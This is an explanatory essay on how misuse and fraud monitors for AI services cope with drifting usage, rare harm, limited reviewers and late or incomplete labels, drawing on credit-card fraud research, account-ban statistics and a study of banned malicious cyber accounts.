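P(*x*) is how common each kind of session is, and P(*y*|*x*) is how likely a session of a given kind is to be harmful rather than legitimate. Drift can change either or both. Statisticians often call a change in P(*x*) alone covariate shift and a change in P(*y*|*x*) concept drift.

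The growth in prompt length is a change in P(*x*). It need not change P(*y*|*x*), since a long coding request may be as likely to be harmful as before. But it can change the base rate of harm, which is the average of P(*y* = 1|*x*) over all sessions. If long sessions are riskier than short ones and become more common, the base rate rises even if no kind of session has become riskier.

Bulk email shows how P(*y*|*x*) can change. Anthropic found that automated sales and outreach work, which includes drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API traffic between November and February. The volume and timing of these requests may look much like those of a phishing campaign. If honest sales teams account for most of the increase, the same pattern of requests is now weaker evidence of phishing than it was.

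Harmful use can also increase without any change in usage records. Suppose 100 accounts each draft 500 emails a day, and 5 of the accounts are phishing. If 20 of them are phishing three months later and all 100 still draft 500 emails a day, the harm has quadrupled while the distribution of recorded usage, P(*x*), has stayed the same.

Unlabeled records contain *x* but not *y*, so an analyst can estimate P(*x*) from them by counting. The analyst can't estimate P(*y*|*x*) from them, because the same records are compatible with 5 phishing accounts, 20 or none. Doing so requires a further assumption, such as that harmful and legitimate sessions each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. The analyst could then estimate the new base rate from the change in P(*x*). But if only a few sessions in ten thousand are harmful, a slight change in legitimate behavior would swamp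 the estimate.

A purely anomaly-based monitor models only P(*x*). Refreshing it with recent data keeps its definition of "unusual" current, but determining whether unusual sessions are still worth investigating requires labels, which arrive late.

### A drift calculation

Lenders often use a number called the population stability index to check whether new loan applicants resemble the earlier ones on whom they built a credit score. An AI monitor can use it to compare two periods of activity. The analyst divides the data into bins and computes

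PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*),

where *p* is a bin's share in the old period and *q* its share in the new one. Identical periods give zero. Suppose the share of short sessions falls from 70 to 50 percent, while medium ones rise from 20 to 25 percent and long ones from 10 to 25 percent.

| Session length | Old share *p* | New share *q* | *q* − *p* | ln(*q*/*p*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
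| Short | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Long | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |

The total is about 0.22. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from the long sessions, because their share grew 2.5-fold.

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Some analysts draw the upper line at 0.2 instead, which makes 0.22 a large change rather than a moderate one. The index also depends on the choice of bins, and merging the medium and long sessions into one bin lowers it to 0.17 for the same data.

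The index also doesn't account for sample size. With only 40 sessions in each period, a difference this large would occur about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. With thousands of independent sessions, chance would be an implausible explanation. But sessions from the same account resemble one another, so ten thousand sessions from a handful of customers provide much weaker evidence than ten thousand from different people.

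A value of 0.22 from a large sample justifies looking for the cause and checking whether alarm thresholds still make sense. For instance, a rule that sent every long session to a reviewer would now flag 25 percent of sessions instead of 10. But the value alone doesn't justify retraining immediately, because a single customer can produce the same value as a general change. Suppose the old period had 1,000 sessions, of which 700 were short, 200 medium and 100 long. If one account then adds 150 medium sessions and 250 long ones while everyone else carries on as before, the new total is 1,400 sessions, split 50/25/25.

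The index also doesn't measure harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 short sessions, 2 in 10,000 medium ones and 10 in 10,000 long ones were originally harmful. If those rates stay the same, the larger share of long sessions raises the base rate from 2.1 to 3.5 in 10,000. If the additional long sessions are all harmless, the rate among long sessions falls to 4 in 10,000 and the base rate hardly changes. The index is 0.22 in both cases.

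### Ways to update a baseline

The simplest method is a sliding window of recent days, as in Cloudflare's rule. A window always lags behind steady growth, and a longer one lags more. If a service's token use grew at the average pace of OpenRouter's paid use in 2026, the current day's use would be about 4 percent above the average of the last 7 days, 19 percent above that of the last 30, and 64 percent above that of the last 90. But short windows contain less data and leave out rare events. An agent that compiles a large report once a month would look anomalous every time under a 7-day window.

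Another method keeps all the data but gives recent days more weight. After each day the monitor computes

new baseline = (1 − λ) × old baseline + λ × today's value.

With λ = 0.1, a day's influence on the baseline halves in about a week. If an account's daily use doubles permanently from 100 requests to 200, the baseline reaches about 152 after 7 days and 196 after 30. With a larger λ, the baseline would catch up sooner, but an intruder's activity would also start to look normal sooner. The monitor needs to store only the latest baseline for each measure, so the method is practical for services with millions of accounts.

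An ensemble runs several baselines at once, which avoids having to choose a single speed of adaptation. A university's monitor might keep one baseline for the past week, one for the past three months and one for the same part of last year's academic calendar, and give more weight to whichever has recently predicted usage best. In September, last year's autumn term is probably a better guide than August. Activity that is high by the three-month baseline but normal by the one-week baseline points to a recent change that has lasted, which someone may want to explain before it becomes part of the three-month baseline.

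Change-detection tests leave the baseline alone until there is enough evidence that it no longer fits. One of them, CUSUM, adds up small departures that would be unremarkable on any single day:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + today's value − old average − allowance).

Suppose an account averages 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 10. The analyst sets the allowance at 5 and the alarm at a sum above 50. If the average rises to 115, the sum grows by about 10 a day and raises the alarm after about six days. An alarm set to go off when a single day's count exceeds 130, three standard deviations above the original average, would usually take about two weeks. The last day the sum was zero gives a rough date for the change, so engineers know which data to use for the new baseline.

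An organization often knows about a change in advance and can plan a baseline reset. Aubakirova and colleagues found that jumps in the use of open-weight (downloadable) models lined up with major releases and persisted after the first few weeks, so waiting for usage to return to the old baseline would not work. When a model is released, the organization could start a new baseline for token use. Until enough data accumulate, it could compare accounts that have switched to the new model with one another. An agent may also need a new behavioral baseline when its underlying model changes.

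A reset should cover only what the event affects. A new model may change how many tokens a developer uses, but that is no reason for the developer's key to appear in another country, so the location baseline can stay. After a price change, the operator can recompute the cost of past sessions at the new prices and keep the full history.

### Gradual or triggered updates

Gradual updating suits slow, continuous change. At the pace of OpenRouter's growth in 2026, a test that triggers retraining whenever average token use rises by 20 percent would do so about every two weeks. Engineers would in effect be retraining on a schedule, and they might stop checking why each retraining was triggered.

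Triggered updating is better when behavior is stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. If a company moves its customer-service agent to a new model on a Monday, a 30-day window will mix old and new behavior for a month and may describe neither well. If the agent used to spend about $5 a session and now spends about $20, the average halfway through the month would be about $12.50, an amount it may never have spent on any session. Resetting the baseline that Monday avoids the mixture but leaves little data to go on for a few days.

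A trigger also lets a person check, before the monitor accepts the change, whether the account's owner expected it and whether one customer is responsible for it. For a service-wide baseline, the operator can limit the influence of very large customers by using the median account or capping each account's contribution. With either safeguard, a customer like the one behind OpenRouter's spike in May 2025 would have had little effect on the baseline for everyone else.

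The two methods also work together. A monitor can update its baseline level gradually every day, update its seasonal factors less often, and pause both updates when a test detects a sudden jump that nobody has explained.

### The pandemic and shopping agents

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic closed shops and kept people at home, abruptly changing how banks' honest customers behaved. The US Census Bureau estimated that online retail sales rose 31.8 percent from the first quarter to the second, to about 16 percent of all retail sales. Many customers were buying online more often, some presumably for the first time. They looked suspicious when compared with their own past behavior, though comparing them with similar customers would have helped. The Census figures show how much spending changed, but they don't measure false alarms or how well any bank's system coped.

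The pandemic probably changed P(*y*|*x*) as well as P(*x*). In April 2020, a first online grocery order from a customer who had always paid in person was weaker evidence of a stolen card than it had been in January, because many more honest customers were placing such orders.

AI shopping agents are undermining a more basic assumption. Payment systems are generally built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted site, as Google pointed out when it announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. Fraud systems rely on it when they check how a customer types, moves the mouse and goes through the checkout, and which device the customer uses. An agent may complete a purchase in seconds from a data center in the middle of the night, with no mouse movements. Merchants used to have good reason to treat such a visitor as a malicious bot, such as one testing stolen card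 numbers, but it may now be a customer's authorized assistant.

As honest agents become common, a monitor that updates its baseline from recent traffic will treat fast, automated checkouts as normal, including those made by thieves' bots. The monitor needs new information to distinguish honest agents from these bots. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, lets an approved agent sign its requests cryptographically so that merchants can recognize it. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't establish that the cardholder wanted the purchase. Google's protocol addresses that by having the user sign a record of what the agent may buy, which a merchant or bank can compare with the order.

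## Setting alarms when harm is rare and reviewers are few

Even with an up-to-date baseline, someone has to decide how unusual a session must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more legitimate sessions, and reviewers must check each one.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how accurate a monitor would have to be on a small computer network. The imagined network writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If *I* stands for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

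P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A*|not *I*)].

P(*A*|*I*) is the detection rate and P(*A*|not *I*) the false positive rate. If the monitor catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 percent of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, that share falls to 58 percent. But with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real, even if the monitor misses nothing. The false positive rate matters so much because nearly all the records involve no intrusion.

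Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate at most about half the alarms being false. No one had tested this in computer security, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would no longer trust the alarms once half were false.

The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates at least ten times too high. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single study of fairly simple detectors. Axelsson concedes that the scenario may be unfair to anomaly detection, because someone using a stolen login would probably leave far more than ten unusual records. The same is true of a stolen API key, which a thief may use for thousands of requests.

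False alarms are an even bigger problem for a large AI service. Suppose it handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 90 percent of those with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The monitor flags 90 harmful sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 0.9 percent of its alarms are real. Detecting all 100 harmful sessions would raise that share only to about 1 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only 90 of the 9,999,900 legitimate sessions, a false positive rate of about 0.0009 percent. The number of harmful sessions is an assumption, but even with 1,000 a day, only about 8 percent of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

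### Waiting for more evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is wasteful because most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which don't require the defender to respond to each alarm immediately.

Waiting for more alarms can help a great deal if they add new information. Suppose one account in 100,000 is harmful, and each check flags a harmful account 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 0.1 percent of the time. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9/0.001, or 900. One alarm raises the probability of harm from 0.001 percent to about 0.9 percent, and a second, independent alarm raises it to 89 percent.

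Alarms on the same account are rarely independent, though. A researcher with an unusual job may trigger the same alarm every day for the same innocent reason, and the tenth alarm then adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

A different kind of check is usually more informative. Suppose the service runs a content classifier on the 10,090 flagged sessions, and the classifier keeps 90 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the legitimate ones. That leaves 81 harmful sessions and about 100 legitimate ones, a precision of 45 percent. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the classifier also tends to mistake unusual work for harm, many more false alarms will remain.

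Waiting has its own cost. At the Mexican software firm whose API key a thief used, each hour of delay cost about $1,700.

### When false alarms double

Suppose legitimate users start working in a new way, and the false positive rate in the 10-million-session example rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The monitor still flags 90 harmful sessions but now raises about 20,000 false alarms, and precision falls to 0.45 percent.

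If a review takes five minutes, the original 10,090 alerts a day would require about 105 people working eight hours each. After the change, the same team falls behind by about 10,000 alerts a day. If they review alerts in order, after a month they are reading alerts that are about 15 days old, and a new alert will wait about a month for review. If they review a random half of each day's alerts, they find about 45 harmful sessions a day rather than 90. The monitor's detection rate is still 90 percent, so a dashboard showing only that figure wouldn't reveal the problem.

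A stricter monitor with 90 true and 90 false alarms a day would need only two reviewers. If its false alarms doubled, a third reviewer could handle the extra work. But a change in behavior that doubles false alarms at a looser threshold may increase them more at a stricter one. If legitimate sessions' scores follow a bell curve, raising them all by about a fifth of a standard deviation doubles false alarms at the 0.1 percent threshold and multiplies them by about two and a half at the 0.0009 percent threshold. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but small shifts in typical behavior often cause large changes in the number of rare, extreme cases that raise alarms.

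### Measuring precision for a fixed number of reviews

Since reviewers can check only so many alerts, it makes sense to judge a monitor by those they actually check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues define alert precision as

*P*ₖ = (number of true positives among the top *k*) / *k*,

where the top *k* are the payments with the highest fraud scores that day. Their industrial partner agreed to assume that investigators could check 100 cards a day. They recommend counting cards rather than payments, because an investigator who calls a cardholder checks all the card's recent payments anyway. An AI provider could count accounts for the same reason.

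Researchers more often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Most thresholds would flag far more cases than anyone could review.

Two hypothetical monitors for the service with 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful, show how misleading AUC can be. The first ranks 100,000 legitimate sessions above every harmful one, and every harmful one above the remaining legitimate sessions. Its AUC is 0.99, but a team that reviews the top 100 sessions finds no harmful ones. The second puts 50 harmful sessions in the top 100 and scatters the other 50 at random among the rest. Its AUC is only about 0.75, but half the team's reviews find harm. Similarly, in experiments by Dal Pozzolo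 and colleagues, the classifier with by far the worst AUC produced more precise alerts than some of the others.

Precision depends on how much fraud there is to find. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' example, 40 of the 100 cards checked are fraudulent, but only 50 fraudulent cards exist that day, so even a perfect system would have a precision of 0.5. Dividing the actual precision of 0.4 by 0.5 gives a normalized precision of 0.8. In their real data, precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A fall in precision can therefore mean that the detector has become worse or that criminals have been less active.

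Banks can calculate the normalized figure only after cardholders have had time to report the frauds that investigators missed. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore recommend using it for tests on past data and using plain precision day to day. An AI provider may never be able to calculate the normalized figure, because often nobody reports the misuse that its monitor misses.

### Choosing how many alarms to raise

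A provider could flag every session that scores above a fixed threshold, flag a fixed share of all sessions, or, as in the model of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, send reviewers a fixed number of alerts each day.

Suppose all three policies start with the same 180 alerts a day, 90 of them harmful. The table shows what happens under each policy after three different changes, assuming harmful sessions are spread evenly among all sessions above the original threshold.

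| Change | Fixed threshold | Fixed share of sessions | Fixed daily number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new legitimate use adds 900 high-scoring sessions a day | 1,080 alerts, 90 harmful | 180 alerts, 15 harmful | 180 alerts, 15 harmful |
| Legitimate traffic doubles | 270 alerts, 90 harmful | 360 alerts, about 90 harmful | 180 alerts, 60 harmful |
| Misuse grows fivefold | 540 alerts, 450 harmful | 180 alerts, 150 harmful | 180 alerts, 150 harmful |

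The fixed threshold keeps flagging the harmful sessions, but that helps only if someone reviews the extra alerts. A team with time to review 180 alerts would find about 15 harmful sessions after the first change, the same as under the other policies. The growing backlog would at least make the change obvious. Drift in the other direction is harder to notice. If legitimate sessions and thieves' sessions both start to score lower, a fixed threshold produces fewer alarms and the service looks safer than it is.

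If a team flags a fixed share of sessions, its workload doubles when traffic doubles, even if misuse doesn't increase. Flagging a fixed number each day protects reviewers from overload, but it leaves most harmful sessions unexamined during a wave of misuse. A daily number is also hard to apply in real time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that real systems usually raise alerts as payments come in, before anyone can rank the whole day's payments. A team would have to estimate the cutoff from earlier days, and after a sudden change it could use up its quota by mid-morning.

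For a small team, the best starting point is probably to review a fixed number of the highest-scoring sessions each day and record both the precision and the lowest score on the list. Precision is 8 percent in the table's first case and 83 percent in the third. If precision falls while the lowest score rises, new legitimate behavior is probably pushing harmful sessions off the list. If both fall, there may be less misuse to find. When the lowest score rises sharply, the provider can bring in extra reviewers until someone finds the cause.

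### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm that is too weak to justify a ban may still justify a cheaper response. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the response to an innocent user. The response is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose a stolen account would lose $1,000 if nobody intervened. An identity check that costs an innocent user $5 worth of time is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the account is stolen, is above about 0.5 percent, so even alarms with a precision of 0.9 percent would justify it. A suspension that costs an innocent user $4,000 is worthwhile only if *p* is above 80 percent.

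| Response | Evidence needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any departure from the baseline | Stops nothing, and adds to the personal data on file |
| Send to a reviewer | A score high enough to make the day's list | Reviewers' time |
| Ask for identity | Signs that someone else may be using the account | A holder who is misusing the account passes the check |
| Slow the account down | Unusual volume without an explanation | A short answer can still do serious harm |
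| Block a request or session | Strong evidence about that request or session | The user can rephrase the request or open another account |
| Ban the account | Repeated or very serious misuse, preferably confirmed by a person | An error costs the user the whole account |

Slowing an account down works particularly well against theft. The Mexican firm normally spent about $6 a day, so a limit of ten times that would have held its losses to about $60 a day instead of roughly $41,000. If the rise had been legitimate and smaller than tenfold, the firm's own programs would have kept running.

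Identity checks suit people better than programs. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to photograph a passport, driver's license or national identity card and take a selfie, which typically takes less than five minutes. A nightly batch job can't do this, so the work stops until its owner responds. Some users can also lose their accounts after a check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes complaints from people who say that Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. These are users' own reports, but a provider should expect some people to avoid a check that might lead to a ban.

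The formula is hardest to apply to the worst misuse. A bank can treat the amount of a payment as the approximate cost of missing a fraud, but there is no agreed figure for the harm of helping someone attack a hospital's computers. If *H* is very large, the formula justifies blocking a request even when the alarm is probably false. Blocking that one request harms an innocent user much less than a ban would, so a provider can be stricter about requests than about accounts. Similarly, a blocking rule in a card system can refuse a payment but leave the card active.

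### What a false alarm costs the user

A shopper whose bank wrongly declines a payment can often use another card, and may be able to fix the problem by answering a text message. Someone who loses an AI account may lose saved work, prepaid credit and a tool they need for their job. If a company loses the account that runs its app, the app may stop working for all its customers.

In late November 2026, Google disabled the entire Google account of a developer who was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its coding app. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google called this "a mistake on our part" and blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts, which it compared to a bank's fraud monitoring. Google said the suspension had nothing to do with AI usage. It restored the account within a day and promised to let more users resolve such suspensions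 themselves by text message. Sharma points out that the developer had a viral post and a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only an appeal form.

Google's account systems cover email, photos and payments as well as AI, so an error in one service can affect the others. Another developer reported that a freeze on a payments account stopped their advertising income and removed a YouTube channel from the program that pays its creators. Google says that when someone breaks the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only that service. A mistaken suspension does much less harm when it covers only one service.

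A case at OpenAI is closer to the problem of drift. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse-Engineer Anything' Is the New Wild West of AI* that software people had taken apart and modified with AI was going viral in October 2026. Some hobbyists used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study their own televisions and other devices. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes users who received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One was a researcher who had been examining Samsung televisions and lost access to about $500. An OpenAI engineer said the blocks were "mostly accidental" and resulted from "difficult decision boundaries". OpenAI restored the researcher's account after 11 days and apologized, according to *禁令解封！* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

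OpenAI hasn't explained what triggered these bans, and it may have been a content classifier rather than a comparison with past behavior. Either way, a legitimate activity that used to be rare became popular within weeks, and some of the people doing it lost their accounts because it resembled hacking.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to about 11 percent.

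These figures don't show how many bans were mistakes. Reversals amounted to only 0.4 percent of bans in the first half of 2026, but about 96 percent of bans were not appealed. Some of those accounts probably belonged to spammers who opened new ones, and others to innocent people who gave up. Applying the 11 percent success rate of appeals to every ban would give 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably far too high because innocent users have more reason to appeal. The bans also cover more than misuse, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons.

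Human review seems more practical for appeals than for every ban. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, and checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 650 full-time reviewers. Checking the 2,200 daily appeals at the same rate would take about 23. A provider that can't review every ban beforehand can at least answer appeals quickly and let people retrieve their work in the meantime. Anthropic lets individual subscribers banned for violating its usage policy export their data without contacting the company.

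## Learning from labels that arrive late and cover only what was caught

Each reviewed alert produces a label that engineers can use to retrain the monitor. An AI provider gets labels mainly for the accounts it catches, whereas a bank eventually gets them for nearly all its payments, though most arrive late and some are wrong.

### Where fraud labels come from

The fastest labels come from investigators who check payments that triggered alerts, but they can check only a small share of all payments. In the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, about 160,000 payments arrived each day, and investigators had time to check about 100 cards.

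Cardholders provide additional labels when they dispute payments they don't recognize. These labels take longer to arrive, partly because the bank has paperwork to complete. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days.

The bank labels a payment genuine if nobody disputes it during the waiting period, and most labels come about this way. Suppose 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and cardholders eventually report 16 of them. The other four enter the training data as genuine, so about 0.04 percent of the "genuine" labels are wrong, which a bank can tolerate. If cardholders reported only 1 percent of frauds, nearly all 20 would be mislabeled, and the lack of a dispute would be almost useless as evidence that a payment was genuine.

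*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a theoretical study of late labels, argues that the delay itself is informative, because an event that hasn't happened after a week is less likely to happen at all. In the example above, if half the reports arrive within ten days, an undisputed payment's chance of being fraudulent falls from 0.20 percent at the start to 0.12 percent on day 10 and 0.04 percent at the end. A bank could use the intermediate figures instead of waiting for the deadline.

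### One classifier for verdicts and another for late labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue against pooling these labels to train one classifier. Investigators' verdicts are recent, while the full set of labels may be out of date when it arrives. Fraud is common among the alerted payments and very rare among the rest. The alerted payments are also an unusual sample, since the classifier chose them because they looked suspicious. In a pooled training set, the verdicts would have little influence because there would be more than a million ordinary payments.

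Their method therefore keeps the two kinds of label apart:

1. Each day, investigators check the 100 cards with the highest scores and label those cards' recent payments.
2. A feedback classifier learns only from the past 15 days of these verdicts.
3. A delayed classifier learns from eight days of payments with complete labels. The newest of these payments are a week old, because the experiment assumes that full labels take seven days.
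4. The system scores each new payment by combining the two classifiers' estimates of the probability of fraud:

*P* = α*P*_F + (1 − α)*P*_D, with α = 0.5.

*P*_F comes from the feedback classifier and *P*_D from the delayed one. Both are random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, here 100. Each tree learns from all the frauds in its training set and about as many randomly chosen genuine payments. Without this balancing, a tree could be right about 99.8 percent of the time by calling every payment genuine, because only about 0.2 percent are fraudulent.

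Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested the method on 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014 and 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015. The table gives the results for the larger set:

| What the classifier learned from | Alerted payments that were fraudulent | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and late labels, combined by the formula | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
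| Verdicts only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Verdicts and late labels, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Every payment of the past week, correctly labeled at once (impossible in practice) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

The combined and pooled versions learned from the same period, so the gain from 61 to 77 percent came from keeping the labels apart. On the smaller data set, the gain was from 54 to 75 percent.

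The last row shows that, surprisingly, a classifier trained on perfect, immediate labels for every payment raised less precise alerts than one trained only on the investigators' verdicts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this is because most payments are plainly genuine, and learning to recognize them does little to help rank the riskiest few. The classifier with perfect labels did have the highest AUC.

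When the researchers lengthened the delay to 15 days and used 30 days of verdicts, the combined method's precision on cards was 38 percent, about the same as before. Most of the benefit came from the verdicts. In the same test, a classifier trained only once reached 23 percent, and one retrained daily on late labels reached only 24 percent. On the smaller data set, these two classifiers reached 20 and 24 percent.

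### The test with inserted drift

To test the method on sudden change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues made ten short streams, each joining two nonconsecutive months. After the join, precision on cards fell by 7.7 percent of its earlier value with the combined method and by 12.5 percent with late labels alone.

These averages combine streams with very different results. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, an earlier version of the study, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues joined data from October 2013 to data from September 2014. After the join, the combined method's precision on payments fell from 79 to 59 percent, while the pooled version's fell from 76 to 39 percent. But when they joined September 2013 to August 2014, both methods became more precise after the change, possibly because the second month had more fraud to find. The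 combined method did better before and after the join in all three streams, which is stronger evidence for it than the size of any one drop.

### A new scheme over 40 days

Suppose a new fraud scheme hits 20 cards a day from day 1, and complete labels arrive after 30 days. Investigators happen to check one of the 20 cards each day. The feedback classifier uses the investigators' verdicts from the past 45 days, and the delayed classifier uses 15 days of complete labels.

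| End of day | Cards hit so far | What the feedback classifier knows | What the delayed classifier knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5 examples | Nothing. Its newest payments are from 26 days before the scheme began |
| 20 | 400 | 20 examples | Nothing. Its newest payments are from 11 days before the scheme began |
| 40 | 800 | 40 examples | Up to 200 examples, from days 1 to 10 |

In practice, the feedback classifier should do better than this, because its first examples would help it put more of the scheme's cards on the list. But if none of the cards is among the daily 100, neither classifier learns anything until day 31, when the scheme has already hit 600 cards. A few cardholders would complain sooner, and an alert investigator might write a rule by hand.

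Averaging the two classifiers' scores can also slow the response. On day 20, the feedback classifier might give one of the scheme's payments a 0.9 probability of fraud and the delayed classifier 0.1, for a combined score of 0.5. A familiar kind of fraud that both rate at 0.9 scores 0.9. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that alerts in practice have scores very close to one, so the new scheme's payments could stay off the list even when the feedback classifier gives them a high score.

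They found little benefit in adjusting α daily. Even choosing the best value each day with hindsight barely helped, and the best values averaged about 0.52. But that test measured average precision over whole streams, which a single new fraud scheme would hardly affect. A bank worried about new schemes could reserve a few of the 100 checks for payments that only the feedback classifier rates as high-risk.

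### Why reweighting the alerts didn't help

Verdicts cover only what the system already suspected. Statisticians call this sample selection bias, and the standard correction, importance weighting, gives each training example the weight

*w* = P(*s* = 1) / P(*s* = 1|*x*, *y*),

where *s* = 1 means that the example is in the training set, *x* is everything recorded about the payment and *y* is its label. If one kind of payment has a 50 percent chance of being in the set and another has a 1 percent chance, each example of the second kind counts 50 times as much.

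When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied these weights to the feedback classifier, its precision fell from 73 to 68 percent on the larger data set and from 73 to 59 percent on the smaller one. They believe this happened because the correction gives the least weight to the payments most likely to be checked, which are also the riskiest and the ones the classifier most needs to learn from. As a check, they replaced the verdicts with labels for randomly chosen payments above €500. Weighting worked there because the choice no longer depended on whether a payment looked fraudulent.

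Weighting can't help with a kind of payment that investigators never check, because the training set has no examples of it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies this problem for insurance claims. If an insurer always investigates the claims with the highest scores, it may never get the evidence to correct a mistaken belief that some kind of claim is safe. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim rated at 60 percent is then 30 times as likely to be chosen as one rated at 2 percent, but either can be chosen. In the paper's simulations, this strategy learned the true pattern of fraud, while always investigating the highest-scoring claims sometimes failed to.

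Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject such exploration as unrealistic. They argue that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each one takes time from a riskier case. A small amount of exploration seems likely to miss few frauds, though. With 37 percent of checked cards fraudulent, giving up checks on the five lowest-ranked alerts each day would miss at most about two frauds, and probably fewer, because those alerts are the least likely to be real. But the simulations that favor exploration are much simpler than a bank's data, so its benefit is also uncertain.

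### What plays the part of a dispute in AI usage

The closest thing to a disputed payment is a complaint from a customer whose API key was stolen. The customer sees charges for usage that wasn't theirs and has a reason to tell the provider. When account holders misuse their own accounts, nobody on the account will complain, and the victim, who is outside it, usually doesn't know whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Banks have a routine process for learning of fraud from customers whose money is at stake, but AI providers have no such process for learning of a phishing victim or a hacked company.

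Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case with both kinds of victim. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, stole AI keys during several break-ins. An attacker used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an identity platform. The key's owner could at least have noticed the usage, but the retail chain had no obvious reason to contact an AI company, even if it called the police.

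Treating sessions as legitimate because nobody had complained would have been dangerous here. If a provider had done so after seven days, the delay in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' main experiments, about two weeks of the attack would have entered the training data as examples of legitimate use by the end of the three weeks.

### A labeled set of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. From summaries of what each account did, the researchers extracted 13,873 observations of attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the methods hackers use. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

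The researchers started with accounts that Anthropic had caught and picked those with enough detail to analyze. The set therefore provides no direct evidence about attackers who were never caught, and it may underrepresent those whom Anthropic banned so early that they left little to study.

This matters for the study's main trend. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers' use of AI is becoming more dangerous, while acknowledging that better detection may have contributed. A hypothetical example shows how much it could contribute. Suppose each half-year has 500 low-risk attackers and 500 higher-risk ones, and Anthropic always catches 20 percent of the low-risk group. If it catches 10 percent of the higher-risk group in the first half and 25 percent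 in the second, the figures are:

| | Low-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Second half | 100 | 125 | 56% |

The result matches the reported rise even though the attackers haven't changed. Guru and colleagues support their interpretation with a shift in techniques, such as more searching for user accounts inside networks that attackers had already entered. This shift is consistent with a real change, but the evidence for it comes from the same caught accounts. The trend may well be real, but these data alone can't establish how much of it is.

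The same problem affects any monitor that learns from the set. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers, which is sensible. The updated classifiers should be better at catching similar accounts, which will make up more of the next labeled set. An attack method that Anthropic has never detected would still be missing from both labeled sets.

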